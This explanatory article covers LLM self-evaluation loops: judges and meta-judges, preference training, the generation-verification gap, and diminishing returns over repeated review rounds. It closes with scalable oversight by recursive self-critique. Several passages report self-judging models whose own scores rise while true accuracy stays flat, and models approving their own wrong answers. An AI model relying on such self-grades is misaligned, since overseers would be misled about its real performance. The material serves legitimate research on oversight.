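# Training and using a model to judge its own judgments: when repeated self-evaluation stops helping

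## What it means for a model to evaluate its own evaluations

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, can grade text as well as write it. Developers have them grade other models' output and, increasingly, their own. Self-evaluation becomes recursive when a model also grades its own grading, and when developers use the results to have the model revise its work or to train it further. Developers use these loops because human graders are slow and expensive, but the loops often stop helping after a few rounds, for reasons that researchers only partly understand.

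Suppose a user asks a model how to get rust off a cast-iron pan. The model explains how to scrub, dry, oil and bake the pan, then adds a paragraph on the history of cast iron. The same model is then given the question, the answer and a five-point rubric, and it scores the answer 4 out of 5 with reasons. Because a language model picks its words with some randomness, repeating the request produces a different justification. Both justifications here give a score of 4, but in justification A the model deducts a point because the history is irrelevant, and in justification B because the answer could have been longer. The model is then given both justifications and has to choose the one that applies the rubric more accurately. It should choose A, because the rubric reserves the fifth point for an answer without extraneous information.

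The pan is an invented example, but the rubric and the comparison prompt come from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which trained a model on such comparisons. A model that scores or compares answers is called a judge or evaluator, and one that scores or compares judgments is called a meta-judge. One model can do both jobs, as it does here, in which case only the prompt differs.

Self-evaluation in a loop can be measured in levels and rounds. The level is the number of layers of evaluation, so judging answers is level one and judging those judgments is level two. A round is one pass through the loop, in which the model produces something, evaluates it, and then either revises it or is retrained. The two counts are independent, so a developer can run ten rounds at level one or a single round at level two.

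### Tools for judging and training

Prompting a model with a rubric requires no training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and described three formats: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution in view. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of answers, while single scores can miss small differences. GPT-4 agreed with human raters over 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but anyone building a loop still has to control for answer order and length.

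A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. People used to do the marking. In a self-judging loop, the model writes several answers and scores them, and the loop pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. A pair can also consist of two judgments of a single answer, such as justifications A and B, with the meta-judge's winner marked as chosen. Training on these pairs directly targets the model's judging. Both kinds of pair record only which response ranked higher, not how much better it is or whether either response is good.

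Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses such pairs to adjust the model's weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to replace a longer procedure, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human preferences and then run reinforcement learning against it. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model, and a constant sets how strongly the method limits drift from that copy. Pairs count for more when the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. This weighting is efficient when the labels are right, but if the model labelled a pair itself and got it wrong, that pair may well be among those that influence training most.

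Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of pairs. The model produces responses, a judge or a test scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Raw scores are awkward to use because 3 out of 5 may be poor on an easy question and excellent on a hard one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 4, 4, 3 and 1 average 3, so before the division the four responses receive +1, +1, 0 and −2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that what matters is how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to every score therefore has no effect on training, and the model can't learn anything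 from a group in which the judge gives every response a 4.

### Review with fixed weights, and retraining

People use "self-improvement loop" for two different procedures. In one, repeated review, the weights stay fixed while the model answers, criticises the answer and rewrites it, sometimes more than once. Any improvement to that answer does not carry over to the next question. Repeated review has a poor record on reasoning tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an influential finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts can make answers worse. Almost all the newer systems in the survey rely on an outside signal, meaning information the model did not produce, such as the result of running a program.

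In the retraining loop, the model's verdicts become preference pairs or rewards, and training on them changes the weights. Both gains and errors can then carry over to questions the model has never seen. The judge changes too, because the same weights answer and judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which codes 114 studies of self-improving systems, distinguishes between a correction to the current answer, a change to the system's retained state, and a change to the evaluator. A self-judging loop that retrains can make the last two changes in one step. Scores from rounds one and four may then come from what are, in effect, different judges, so comparing them is risky.

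Retraining loops also differ in what they count as a round. Each round of *Meta-Rewarding* draws 5,000 prompts, builds pairs from them and trains once on all the pairs. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on rewards from a copy of itself and updates the copy after every training step, so its rounds are far more frequent and each uses far less data. A report that a model stopped improving after three rounds therefore means little without the size of a round.

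### What "diminishing returns" can mean

In the mildest case, each round still helps, but less than the one before. *Meta-Rewarding* includes a comparison model that was trained in each round to answer but not to judge. It was tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 26.93%, 30.38%, 34.87% and 35.49% after the four successive rounds. The third round added 4.49 points and the fourth 0.62. If each round takes little compute, a developer might reasonably keep going.

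A plateau is the point after which further rounds bring no measurable gain. If each prompt is treated as an independent win or loss, the standard error of a 35% win rate on 805 prompts is about 1.7 points, which is larger than the gain in that fourth round. We therefore can't tell from the four numbers whether the model was still improving slowly or had stopped. Rerunning the whole loop from the start would show how much the results vary by chance, but this is uncommon. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, only 22% of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop.

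Liu and colleagues report that the rewards a model produces for itself eventually saturate, and that training past this point degrades performance on tasks unlike the training data. It then makes sense to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, but this requires a measure that detects the decline when it happens.

The loop's own score may not track accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite a study of self-play, in which a model generates its own training tasks. The model's judge accepted more and more of its outputs, but accuracy did not change when measured against held-out truth, meaning correct labels that are never available to the model or its training reward. Any claim about diminishing returns therefore needs to specify which quantity is diminishing.

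### Where the idea came from

Three early proposals dealt with the limits of human labelling. People cannot label everything, and on hard enough tasks they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. The method was intended for training systems on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly, but the experiments used simple algorithmic problems. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei described the human role as indirect supervision and called the work preliminary.

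A month later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A user's feedback trains a reward model, which is then used to train an agent. That agent helps the user evaluate the next agent, which may work in a domain the user could not judge alone. They presented it as a research direction with no guarantee of success.

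*Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced all human labels of harmfulness in training with the judgments of a model applying a short list of written principles. One stated motive was to avoid collecting new labels every time the objective changed.

Both 2018 schemes keep a person at the base of the recursion, and *Constitutional AI* keeps principles that people wrote. Loops like *Meta-Rewarding* rely on people much less. After initial training on responses that humans had ranked, one model answers, judges its answers and compares its own judgments with no new human labels. The arguments for the earlier proposals don't automatically apply to these loops, because the evaluator in those proposals had help from outside the model being trained.

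### Why it could work, and why it might not

A model might improve by judging its own answers, because judging may be easier than answering. Most people can tell that a sofa does not fit through a door without being able to design one that does. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If this also holds within a single model, its verdicts contain information that its answers lack, and training on the verdicts can bring that information into the answers.

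They also named an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking whether "yes" is correct is the same work as answering, so the judge has no advantage. They argued that the advantage returns once the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. This matters at level two because a bare score of 4 gives a meta-judge almost nothing to check without grading the answer again. A written justification contains claims about the answer and the rubric, which the meta-judge can compare with the text.

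A model that judges its own answers uses the same weights for both tasks, so it is liable to make the same mistakes in each. Judging also isn't always easier than answering. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and with the default prompt it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. At least one of these misjudgments concerned an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when asked separately; the answers it was shown had misled it. Failures fell to 6 of 20 when the judge reasoned step by step, and to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten questions and a 2023 model. In this test, the model was worse at judging than at answering, which is bad for repeated self-evaluation, but its verdicts also understated its ability, and a better judging procedure recovered part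 of the difference.

Whether repeated self-evaluation helps seems to depend largely on what kind of mistake the model makes. Some mistakes are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and a second look has a fair chance of catching them. Others come from what the model has learned. If it learned from its training data that a little dish soap ruins cast iron, it will probably say so in its answer, give marks for the warning when it judges that answer, and prefer the justification that praises the warning when it judges its own judgments. Another level or round of judging doesn't help, and retraining may entrench the error. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) conclude in their survey of the method, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, that stacking models as judges of each other has limited value, because the models share similar biases and meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency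 rather than truth.

That may understate the value of consistency a little. A meta-judge that knew nothing about rust could still establish that Justification A was the better reading of the rubric, but not whether the advice on removing the rust was correct. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a model can teach itself for each model and task. They usually use the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers that score well in the model's own verification.

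## Checking whether a model judges better than it answers

A developer can measure the generation-verification gap before building a self-judging loop. The test requires a set of questions with known answers but no training. The model answers each question many times, then judges each of its answers without seeing the correct one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defined the measure.

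Suppose a model answers one word problem 100 times and gets it right 60 times. It then judges its own answers and keeps 50, of which 40 are correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, so the gap is 20 points. A perfect judge would have raised accuracy by 40 points. The relative gap is the actual gain divided by this possible gain, which here is 20/40, or one half. Song and colleagues introduced the relative form because a model that is already right 99% of the time cannot have a gap above one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

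Over a whole benchmark, the two quantities are:

gap = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers) / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

The relative gap is calculated by dividing the gap by the error rate for each question and then averaging, so it is not the same as the overall gap divided by the overall error rate. The 72-billion-parameter model Qwen-1.5 scored 74.55% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, and had a gap of 3.55 points with one type of judging prompt. Dividing that gap by the overall error rate gives about 14%, but Song and colleagues report a relative gap of 21.82%.

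The judge's own accuracy is a different number again. In the example with 100 answers, the judge accepts 40 of the 60 correct answers and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones, so 70 of its 100 verdicts are right. A judge that accepted everything would still be right 60 times, but its gap would be zero. For a single question, let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *T* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

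gap = *a*(1 − *a*)(*T* − *F*) / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

The gap is positive only if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. No matter how good the judge is, the gap is zero when *a* is 0 or 1, because the answers are then all wrong or all correct.

### From a gap to a better model

A positive gap does not guarantee that retraining will help. Song and colleagues list three conditions for a successful round. The model's answers must vary in quality, so it cannot always give its single most likely answer. The verification must be informative, which the gap measures. The retraining must be faithful, meaning the new model's ordinary answers are about as accurate as the old model's filtered ones. If retraining loses at most ε points relative to the filtered answers, accuracy rises by at least the gap minus ε. In the example, a loss of 3 points would leave the new model at 77%.

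Measuring the gap between how well a model judges and how well it answers separately helps explain why accuracy stays flat after a round. If the gap was 20 points, the problem is the retraining, whereas better retraining would not have helped if the gap was zero.

### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues worked with base models, which have been pre-trained but not given the later tuning that turns them into chat assistants. That tuning can already include self-improvement, which would make the results harder to interpret. The models came from several generations of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model produced 128 answers per question and one verdict on each answer. The researchers compared several judging formats: the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", written reasoning followed by a yes-or-no verdict or a score from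 1 to 10, and a knockout tournament between answers.

On GSM8K, most medium and large models had gaps of between 2 and 4 points when they reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict. Qwen-1.5 14B had a gap of 1.79 points with that prompt, but accuracy fell by as much as 5.61 points when the filter instead kept the answers with the highest probability of "Correct". A developer who finds no gap with one prompt should therefore try another before giving up on the model. Combining formats can also help. For Qwen-2 7B, the gap was 4.66 points with the best single format and 5.46 points when the filter kept only the answers that passed three formats.

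Larger models tended to capture more of the available gain. When Qwen-1.5 models scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose from about zero at 0.5B to 15% at 72B, although the 7B model did slightly worse than the 4B one. Song and colleagues suggest that, with a suitable format, the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

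The gap almost disappeared on factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed that figure by less than 0.3 points. The researchers argue that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking an answer draws on the same knowledge as giving it.

Most models had no useful gap on sudoku either, even though solving a large puzzle is far harder than checking a finished grid. Song and colleagues tested them on 288 small 4-by-4 puzzles. Qwen-2 72B was the main exception, with filtering raising its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2, but Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B had slightly negative gaps, so size alone was not enough. The researchers suspect that the models had seen much more checked mathematics than checked sudoku in pre-training, but they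 proposed this after seeing the results, so it is more a guess than a finding. Whatever the cause, a task being easy to check in principle does not establish that a given model can check it.

### What happened when the loop ran repeatedly

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each round, a model answered GSM8K questions, reasoned about each answer and accepted or rejected it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the accepted answers, and the new model answered and judged in the next round. They also tried updating the model by reinforcement learning.

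The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size, and the 72B model did not keep improving for longer than the 7B one. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the gap took about four rounds to disappear. When the 7B model judged by the probability of "Correct", its gap was close to zero after one round. Before any retraining, the four models' gaps on GSM8K were already small, between 1.8 and 4.1 points when measured with yes-or-no verdicts.

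The researchers also tracked pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Over the rounds, the 7B model's pass@k rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*. The retrained model was more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts, but it had lost some correct answers that the original model reached only occasionally.

A judge can cause this loss by preferring a common mistake to a rare correct answer. For example, 90 of 100 answers to a question might give a wrong total of 18, while the other 10 give the correct total of 24. If the judge accepts 80% of the 18s and 40% of the 24s, the next training set contains 72 wrong answers and 4 right ones. Assuming the model reproduces those proportions, the correct share falls from 10% to about 5%, and another round with the same acceptance rates takes it below 3%. On questions where the judge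 prefers the right answer, the correct share rises towards 100%. In both cases the answers become nearly all alike, and the formula above then gives a gap near zero. The loop stalls because the judge has almost no differing answers to choose between, even on questions the model still gets wrong.

Song and colleagues tested part of this account by replacing the 7B model's judge. Pass@k did not fall when the correct labels served as the judge, but it fell again when the 72B model was a fixed judge. This suggests that the loss of diversity comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts, rather than from repeated training alone. It is less clear that this loss causes the stall. Song and colleagues call it a potential reason, but the gap would also shrink if the model had already learned all it could from its judge.

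*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) provides some support for the causal explanation. It reports the same narrowing of answers in training without labels, and that a method designed to encourage novel answers improved reasoning while preserving more alternative solutions. This evidence is not conclusive, because encouraging novelty could also help for other reasons.

The loss of diversity also occurs in newer models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) cites an experiment on Qwen3-8B that used self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. A developer who tracked only single-attempt accuracy would have considered the training a success. Measuring pass@k at a large *k* adds little work, because the gap test already requires many answers per question.

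The early rounds can still help. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used a simpler signal than a judge's verdict, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. At its peak, this roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy and matched training on correct labels for two of the datasets. Further training could then make performance collapse, but stopping early avoided this.

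### When better formatting looks like better reasoning

After the first round, the 7B and 14B models in the experiment by Song and colleagues improved by more than the gap could explain. Suppose a model with a 4-point gap improves from 50% to 60% after retraining. Its judging accounts for 4 of those 10 points, so the other 6 must come from something else.

In this case the improvement was in formatting. The strict scoring method looked for the answer in a required phrase, so it marked correct answers written another way as wrong. A more lenient method searched the text for the answer. The two methods disagreed before training and agreed after the first round, because the model had learned to use the required phrase. That is useful if another program has to read the answers, but it is not better arithmetic. Scoring every round with both methods would show when a higher score comes from formatting.

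### The dispute over small models

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves in this way. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* that evaluating text is easier than generating it, even for models with under a billion parameters. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

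*Mind the Gap* states that the gap was zero or negative in nearly all formats for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, but its detailed GSM8K results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B had positive gaps in seven of eight settings. Four of these were below 1 point, and the largest was 4.59. The gaps for Llama-2 7B ranged from 0 to 2.33. "Small and unreliable" would be a fairer description than "non-positive".

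Pang and colleagues asked FLAN-T5 models to write a sentence using given concepts, such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*. People judged whether each sentence succeeded, and the same model then judged, yes or no, whether the sentence used all the concepts.

| Model size | Sentences that were correct | Model's verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 780M | 27% | 42% |
| 3B | 39% | 54% |
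| 11B | 60% | 66% |

Verdicts were right more often than sentences at every size, but this comparison does not measure the gap. At 780M, 73% of the sentences were bad, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 73% of the time. The model's verdicts were right only 42% of the time. Even if it accepted every good sentence, it must also have accepted about four-fifths of the bad ones, so filtering would raise accuracy from 27% to 32% at most. The gap is therefore at most about 5 percentage points and could be negative.

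*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) explains why a judge's accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model judges better than it answers. Accuracy depends on the share of answers that are bad, which varies from model to model. A judge can also score well by recognising which questions are hard, whereas a self-evaluation loop needs a judge that can choose between answers to the same question. The paper recommends letting the judge pick from several answers and measuring the quality of its picks.

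Pang and colleagues report something similar for 12 reasoning tasks. When the 780M model picked the best of several of its own answers, its average accuracy was 28.4%, against 31.2% when it gave its most likely answer. This is discouraging, but the candidates were random samples, which are often worse than a model's most likely answer, so the model's picks may still have been better than an average sample. In another test, the model replaced an answer only if it judged the answer incorrect, and average accuracy on the 12 tasks rose from 34.4% to 36.1%.

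Their strongest evidence comes from training. Reinforcement learning on the model's own verdicts, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, raised the 780M model's average from 31.2% to 37.1%. At smaller sizes, some of the improvement may again be due to format. On a task about tracking three shuffled objects, an 80M model went from 2.4% to 8%, but guessing among three options would score about 33%. The untrained model was probably failing to give a valid option most of the time, and training may mainly have taught it to give one more often.

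The tasks and models also differ. Checking whether a sentence contains four words is much easier than checking several steps of arithmetic, and FLAN-T5 had been instruction-tuned, unlike the base models in *Mind the Gap*. Small models can probably have a usable gap on tasks that are very easy to check, but this evidence is not enough to support the claim that evaluation is generally easier for them.

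### Recognising a flaw without being able to state it

Pang and colleagues also respond to earlier work in which models failed to correct themselves. They argue that those methods often required the model to write detailed feedback, which can be as hard as the original task, while their own method needs only a score. Saunders and colleagues had measured this difference four years earlier.

They fine-tuned OpenAI models to summarise some aspect of a text, to state whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. For example, one summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the useful criticism was that the kingdom is in a video game. They trained one model on all the tasks together, so that any knowledge it used to write summaries was also available for criticising them.

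The researchers then compared two ways of choosing between a pair of answers. The first used the model's probability that an answer was flawed. The second used the model's written criticisms, with people rating how serious each criticism was. For summaries, the probability led to better choices, which suggests that the model had detected problems it did not write down. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own work, but they also got better at detecting flaws, and the difference between the two methods stayed about the same. The probability also led to better choices on a logic puzzle, but written criticisms worked better on addition and on a reading comprehension task.

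Some of the difference may not reflect hidden knowledge. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise a particular human writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries tend to have flaws. The models were also from 2022 and trained specifically to write criticisms. Still, the result matters for a meta-judge because, if a score is right for a reason that its justification leaves out, the meta-judge may prefer a worse judgment with a better explanation.

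### Results from newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not shown that judging is generally easier than answering. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that studies usually find verification easier, but it also discusses a software-testing study in which models were better at writing checks for a program than at recognising which checks were correct.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate the trivia results in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the old facts faster than the ability to recognise them. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A self-judging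 model could therefore approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score half the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time, and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. If those rates applied to its own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. They probably do not apply, because a model's own wrong scores are ones it rated likely enough to produce, which makes them harder to reject than the altered scores the researchers supplied. Davidson and colleagues did not test this filtering, so their results are compatible with the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues found on trivia. A developer should run the test on the model's own answers.

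The largest recent comparison is less encouraging for self-judging. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using essentially the same measure as the gap. Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging those of related models, and most from judging those of a different model family. Models that were better at answering were also better judges overall, but they gained no more from judging themselves because they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

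This appears to contradict the finding that the gap grows with scale. Lu and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues studied older models, and their own results also show larger gains for the older families. The measure may also explain part of the disagreement, because Song and colleagues found growth only in the relative gap, while Lu and colleagues measured the absolute gap.

The gains were smallest for models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 family. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while answering. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Finding these phrases doesn't prove that the checking worked or that it caused the small gains. But if the explanation is right, a separate judging step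 mostly repeats checks these models have already done.

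## Repeating review without retraining: more rounds and more levels

A developer who has found a gap can use it without training anything. In the loop that takes the least compute, the model reviews its earlier answer or verdict and either keeps it or changes it. Each round requires only more model calls, so it is tempting to run many.

### How accuracy changes from round to round

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 answers, and 70 of the verdicts are right. The same model then reviews the verdicts. It reverses half of the 30 wrong ones, which gains 15, and a tenth of the 70 right ones, which loses 7. The judge now has 78 right verdicts.

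Let *p* be the share of verdicts that are right, *h* the share of wrong verdicts that a review reverses, and *f* the share of right verdicts that it reverses. After one round, the share of right verdicts is:

*p′* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

With *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, accuracy goes from 0.70 to 0.78, then 0.812, then 0.825. It stops changing when the verdicts lost, *pf*, balance the verdicts gained, (1 − *p*)*h*. This gives:

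limit = *h* / (*h* + *f*)

The limit in the example is 0.833. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − *h* − *f*, or 0.4 here, so three rounds bring the judge to within one percentage point of it. The gains shrink even though the reviewer is as good in round three as in round one.

The starting accuracy has no effect on the limit. If a judge with the same *h* and *f* starts at 90%, one round of review lowers its accuracy to 86%, and further rounds bring it down towards 83.3%. Review lowers accuracy whenever it is above the limit. For a given rate of fixing errors, the more accurate the judge, the smaller the share of right verdicts a reviewer can reverse without lowering accuracy. At 90%, a reviewer that fixes half of all errors must reverse no more than about 5.6% of the right verdicts.

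A constant *h* is probably too optimistic, because the same model has to find errors that it has already missed. Suppose that 18 of the 30 wrong verdicts are slips, which a review corrects 80% of the time, and 12 are learned errors, which come from something false the model learned in training and are corrected 5% of the time. Suppose also that reviews introduce no new mistakes. In the first round *h* is still 0.5, but that round removes most of the slips and leaves nearly all the learned errors, so *h* drops to 0.23 in the second round and 0.10 in the third. Accuracy after three rounds is about 90%, compared with 96% if *h* had stayed constant.

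### Testing the formula on real models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula for answers instead of verdicts. Their equivalent of *h* is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, which is lower than the chance that the answer changes, because the model can replace one wrong answer with another. They estimated *h*, *f* and the starting accuracy from a single round of review and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds.

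The researchers tested the predictions over five rounds with eight models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo, on eight datasets covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and other tasks. The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely, but they assessed the fit by plotting the curves together, which gives only a rough idea of how large the errors were.

In a more demanding test, they replaced Llama3-8B's initial answers so that its accuracy started at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Repeated review brought its accuracy to the same level each time, so the model got worse when all its initial answers were correct, as the formula predicts.

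They also simulated a perfect checker by stopping the review of each question as soon as the answer was correct. This makes *f* zero and raises the limit to 100%. Accuracy rose well above the limit for ordinary review, but the simulation needed the correct answers, so the improvement came from an outside signal.

For Llama3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round, which seems to conflict with the argument that *h* falls. New mistakes may explain this. If each round of review also turns a tenth of the right verdicts into slips, *h* in the mixed example falls from 0.5 to 0.41 in the second round and then stays there, because new slips replace the ones that review fixed. The prompt may also matter, because Yang and colleagues asked the question again with the previous answer in view, which is closer to answering from scratch than to searching for an error. A developer with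 some labelled questions can measure both rates in the first two rounds. If *h* has dropped by the second round, a forecast based on the first will be too high.

### Experiments on the number of rounds

Early results on self-correction appeared to contradict each other. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model writes an answer, gives itself feedback and revises the answer. According to *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025), Self-Refine improved how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated code, reasoned mathematically and invented acronyms. Self-Refine's prompts included examples and asked for specific, usable feedback. Huang and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023).

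The formula allows both results. If most first drafts have room for improvement, review can do little harm, but if most answers are already right, even a small *f* can spoil more answers than review corrects. The prompt also affects *f*. Yang and colleagues attribute some failures to poor prompts and give "Are you sure?" as an example. A model that treats this question as a sign that it was wrong will abandon some right answers.

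Park tried to prevent such losses. Llama 3.3 70B answered requests with constraints, such as a maximum length or a required number of items. It scored its answer on each constraint separately and then edited only the faulty parts, because rewriting the whole answer often broke constraints it had already met. The model had outside help from a stronger model, which extracted the constraints from each request, and from a program that counted characters.

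Answer quality rose for about three rounds and then levelled off, while processing time kept growing. Quality here meant how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the revised answer to the original, not whether the answer was correct. The comparison also included only cases in which the loop had made the answer follow the constraints more closely. In the main experiment, the final answer outscored the original in only 11,686 of 30,000 cases. Leaving out the other cases hides much of the damage that review can do, so the plateau is better evidence of when the benefits run out than of the net effect.

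The design of the review strongly affected the results. Judging on both quality and adherence to the instructions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the revised answer 65.79% of the time with the full method. This fell to 48.05% when the model reviewed all the constraints in a single prompt. A developer whose loop has stopped improving answers may gain more from changing the review than from adding a fourth round.

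Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, ran 20 rounds with newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had access to all its previous attempts and any feedback on them. The researchers compared no feedback, the model's own feedback, and an outside signal. The outside signal was the result of running the code for programming tasks, and a statement of whether the answer was right or wrong for the others. The table gives the average of the models' best scores over the 20 rounds.

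| Benchmark | No feedback | Own feedback | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.78% | 82.22% | 89.05% |
| OmniMath (mathematics) | 65.17% | 67.52% | 79.61% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 72.57% | 75.69% | 74.50% |
| LiveBench (programming) | 60.16% | 69.94% | 75.78% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.02% | 81.03% | 99.52% |
| EvaLearn (learning from earlier problems) | 44.91% | 51.73% | 57.05% |

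The models' own feedback added 1 to 10 points over simply trying again. The outside signal usually added more, but the GPQA figure is misleading because the questions are multiple choice, and a model told each time that its answer is wrong can eliminate options until one is left.

Reporting the best of 20 rounds also inflates every column. Suppose a model gives the same answers to 24 of 30 questions in every round and guesses each of the other six correctly half the time. Its best round out of 20 would beat its average by about two questions, or 7 points, even if the model never improved. A user who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell which round was best. The comparison between columns is fairer, because all three conditions had 20 chances.

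Some of the benefit did not depend on the feedback's content. Tu and colleagues told two models after every attempt that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. GPT-5 mini still reached 91.7% on AIME, against 93.3% with its own feedback, a difference of half a question. It may have needed little more than a prompt to try again. The weaker o4-mini dropped from 91.1% with its own feedback to 83.3% when it was always told its answer was wrong, and to 73.3% when it was always told its answer was right.

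On one task, BrowseComp-Plus, most models did worse with their own feedback than with none. The task requires models to search documents for facts outside their training data. This result fits the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues found on trivia.

The researchers extended the loop to 50 rounds for GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and o3-mini. On AIME, the average gain was 16.7% over the first 20 rounds and 2.2% over the next 30. On OmniMath, it was 21.2% and then 3.5%. They don't say which feedback the models received in this run, so the results are weak evidence about self-evaluation in particular. If the gains again refer to the best score so far, which can never fall, the small late improvements may be luck.

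These models improved for longer than Park's, but the two experiments are too different to establish a standard number of rounds. In Park's loop, the model kept revising one answer based on its own scores, while the models in the longer loop could try a different solution each time and learn from a growing record of failures. In both experiments, most of the gain came early.

### Adding levels instead of rounds

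A developer can also add a level by having the model review the review. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) hypothesises that the task gets easier with each level, because criticising a critique is easier than writing it, much as checking an answer may be easier than producing one. If so, people who cannot evaluate an AI system's work directly could supervise the system by judging an argument about the work.

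The experiments had three arrangements. In the first, people criticised other people's work, then the critiques, then critiques of those critiques. In the second, an AI wrote a chain of critiques of its own output and people evaluated the chain. In the third, AI systems did all the work. The paper reports support for the hypothesis and says the human-only results motivated the experiments with AI.

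Strong results with people would not show that a model gains from an extra level of its own review, because a second person may have knowledge that a second pass by the same model can't add. Only the all-AI arrangement is close to a self-judging loop, and even there it matters whether one model or several write the critiques.

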